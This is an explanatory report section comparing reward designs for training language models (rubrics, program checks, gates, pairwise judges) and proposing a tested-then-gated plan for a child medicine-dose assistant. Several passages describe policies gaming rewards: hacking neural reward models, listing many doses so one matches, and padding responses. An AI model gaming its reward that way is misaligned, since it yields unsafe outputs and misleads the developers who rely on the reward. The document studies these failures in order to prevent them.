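Multiplying correctness by a score for reasoning produced almost no gain in one study and an average gain of 4 to 5 points in the other. The studies used different judges, training problems and algorithms, and lucky guesses may have been more common in one set of problems. A developer can estimate the benefit beforehand by reading a sample of correct answers and counting how many have flawed reasoning. Results from the judges described earlier, whose training reward multiplied a score for the verdict by a score for the reasons, support the same approach in a different task.

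### Rubrics joined with code

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) prepare a weighted rubric and a set of small programs for each prompt before training. GPT-5 writes the rubric, and a Qwen3 model writes the programs, which check explicit constraints such as length, counts and forbidden words. During training, a judge marks each rubric criterion as met, partly met or unmet, and separately rates the whole response from 0 to 10. The reward is an average of the rubric score, the share of programs passed and the overall rating.

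They compared versions of this reward on one 7-billion-parameter policy, with the same prompts and training budget.

| Reward | IFEval (instructions) | WritingBench | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.1 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork classifier | 56.1 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall rating and code | 69.2 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

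The classifier improved writing about as much as the other rewards did, but its results on explicit instructions were mixed. The policy's IFEval score fell by a point, while its score on IFBench, another instruction-following test, rose from 13.4 to 17.9. The full reward raised IFEval to 69.2 and IFBench to 21.3. Because the reward is an average, high scores on other parts can still offset a failed check. If all three parts count equally, a response that fails its only program check but scores 0.9 on the other two parts earns 0.60. A hard safety requirement therefore needs a gate.

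*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate, built at Huawei for questions about images. A language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a position, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. A judge scores the criteria that need interpretation. If a response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, its reward is zero. The method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more than rewarding only the final answer, across 15 benchmarks and three training sets. ProRubric's grouped criteria apply the same idea less strictly, since a response can fail one group and still earn credit for another.

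A gate can also save money if it runs before the judge. In *PrismaCoder* (2026), code that fails to run or to render its image gets zero, and the judge applies the rubric only to the rest.

### Scoring responses one at a time or in pairs

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge should apply a rubric to single responses or to pairs. For each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy writes eight responses, and the judge compares every pair on every criterion. Each response gets a win rate on each criterion, and its reward depends on how close those win rates are to the best in the group and how far they are from the worst.

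| Judging method | Average of four tests | Judge calls per group |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one criterion per call | 63.0 | 112 |
| Pairs, all criteria in one call | 62.2 | 28 |
| Single responses, same reward formula | 57.9 | not reported |
| Single responses, best competing method | 57.4 | 8 |

Asking about all criteria at once kept most of the benefit and used 74% fewer tokens, though still about seven times as many as the best single-response method. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the same Qwen model judged responses in both training and testing. Almost two thirds of the gain over single-response scoring came from AlpacaEval 2, which also compares pairs of responses. Scores on the other three tests rose by 1.4 to 4.3 points.

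The moving weights of Yuan and Fan's team did poorly in this comparison, averaging 52.2, so their success in maths may not carry over to open-ended requests.

Pairwise win rates only rank responses against each other, so they are unsafe as the sole reward for medical advice. If all eight responses in a group give a wrong dose, one of them still wins the most comparisons, and training makes it more probable. An exact check of the dose has to come before the comparison.

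### What developers disclose

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it reported that it had avoided neural reward models, for both outcomes and steps, when training the model to reason. It gave two reasons: a policy may hack such a reward model during large-scale training, and retraining the reward model takes extra resources. The rewards came from rules instead, such as the strict answer matching that Wang and colleagues describe. DeepSeek still used reward models for general requests, which rules could not score.

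By 2026, developers were using a wider range of reward signals. Weng and colleagues cite technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and the 2025 report on Kimi K2, as signs that developers use rubrics, generative judges and programs in large-scale training. DeepSeek-V4, for example, moved from scalar reward models to a rubric-guided judge. Gnani.AI's report is unusually useful because it describes what went wrong in failed runs, including a loss of translation ability and a reward that eliminated the model's reasoning.

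Staff at Huawei, Alibaba, Amazon, Meituan and StepFun wrote or co-wrote the papers behind several of the experiments in this section, but a company's research paper does not establish how it trained its products. Outsiders also cannot learn much from the name of a reward type. To judge the risk of reward hacking, they would need to know how the signals were combined, the judge's error rates, the held-out measurements and why training stopped.

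### A plan for the medicine-dose assistant

This plan is an inference from the evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It starts with training questions, which a program can generate from a child's weight, a dose per kilogram and a concentration, along with the correct answers. Some questions should leave out the weight, so that the correct response is to ask for it. A pharmacist should approve the formulas, the rounding rules and the rubric.

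A response earns the main reward only if its stated dose matches the computed one and it contains no dangerous advice, such as doubling the dose when a fever persists. A language model that cannot see the correct dose extracts the stated one, and a program compares the two. A response that states several different doses fails, because otherwise the policy could learn to list many doses so that one matches. Before using a judge to check for dangerous advice, the developer measures how often it misses planted examples.

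Responses that pass earn 0.5, plus up to 0.5 more in proportion to their points on the rest of the rubric. The working, the spacing, the daily maximum and when to seek help are worth 2 points each, and a friendly tone is worth 1. Leaving out unnecessary material is worth another 2, because policies trained on rubrics tend to pad. If A, B and C are all free of padding, A gets 4 of the 11 points and a reward of 0.68, C gets 9 points and a reward of 0.91, and B gets no reward because it doesn't pass.

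Before training, the developer should measure how often the policy gets each type of question right. If it almost never does, the developer should first fine-tune it on worked examples, because otherwise every answer in most groups will score zero. The calculation is short enough for a program to check, so a process reward model is unnecessary. If many correct doses come from faulty working, PAPO's second advantage term is the best-supported addition.

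Three measurements stay out of the reward:

- dose accuracy on 400 new questions, including units and wordings that the training set lacks
- the preference of a judge from another model family, which compares the policy with its starting version in both orders and does not see the rubric
- a pharmacist's reading of a few dozen responses, chosen partly at random and partly from those with the highest rewards

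The developer runs the first two checks every 25 steps and the third every 100, and also tracks response length. At 95% accuracy, 400 questions give a margin of error of about 2 points, so a one-point drop could be noise. Training should stop when accuracy or the outside judge's preference is clearly below its best value at two checks in a row, even if the reward is still rising. It should stop immediately if the pharmacist finds a new kind of dangerous advice. The developer then returns to the best earlier checkpoint and tests it on questions that weren't used to choose it.

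If the final test finds no dangerous errors in 300 responses, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The program that checked doses in training should therefore stay in use afterwards. When a parent's question includes the child's weight and the medicine's concentration, the program can recompute the dose and block any response that gives a different one.
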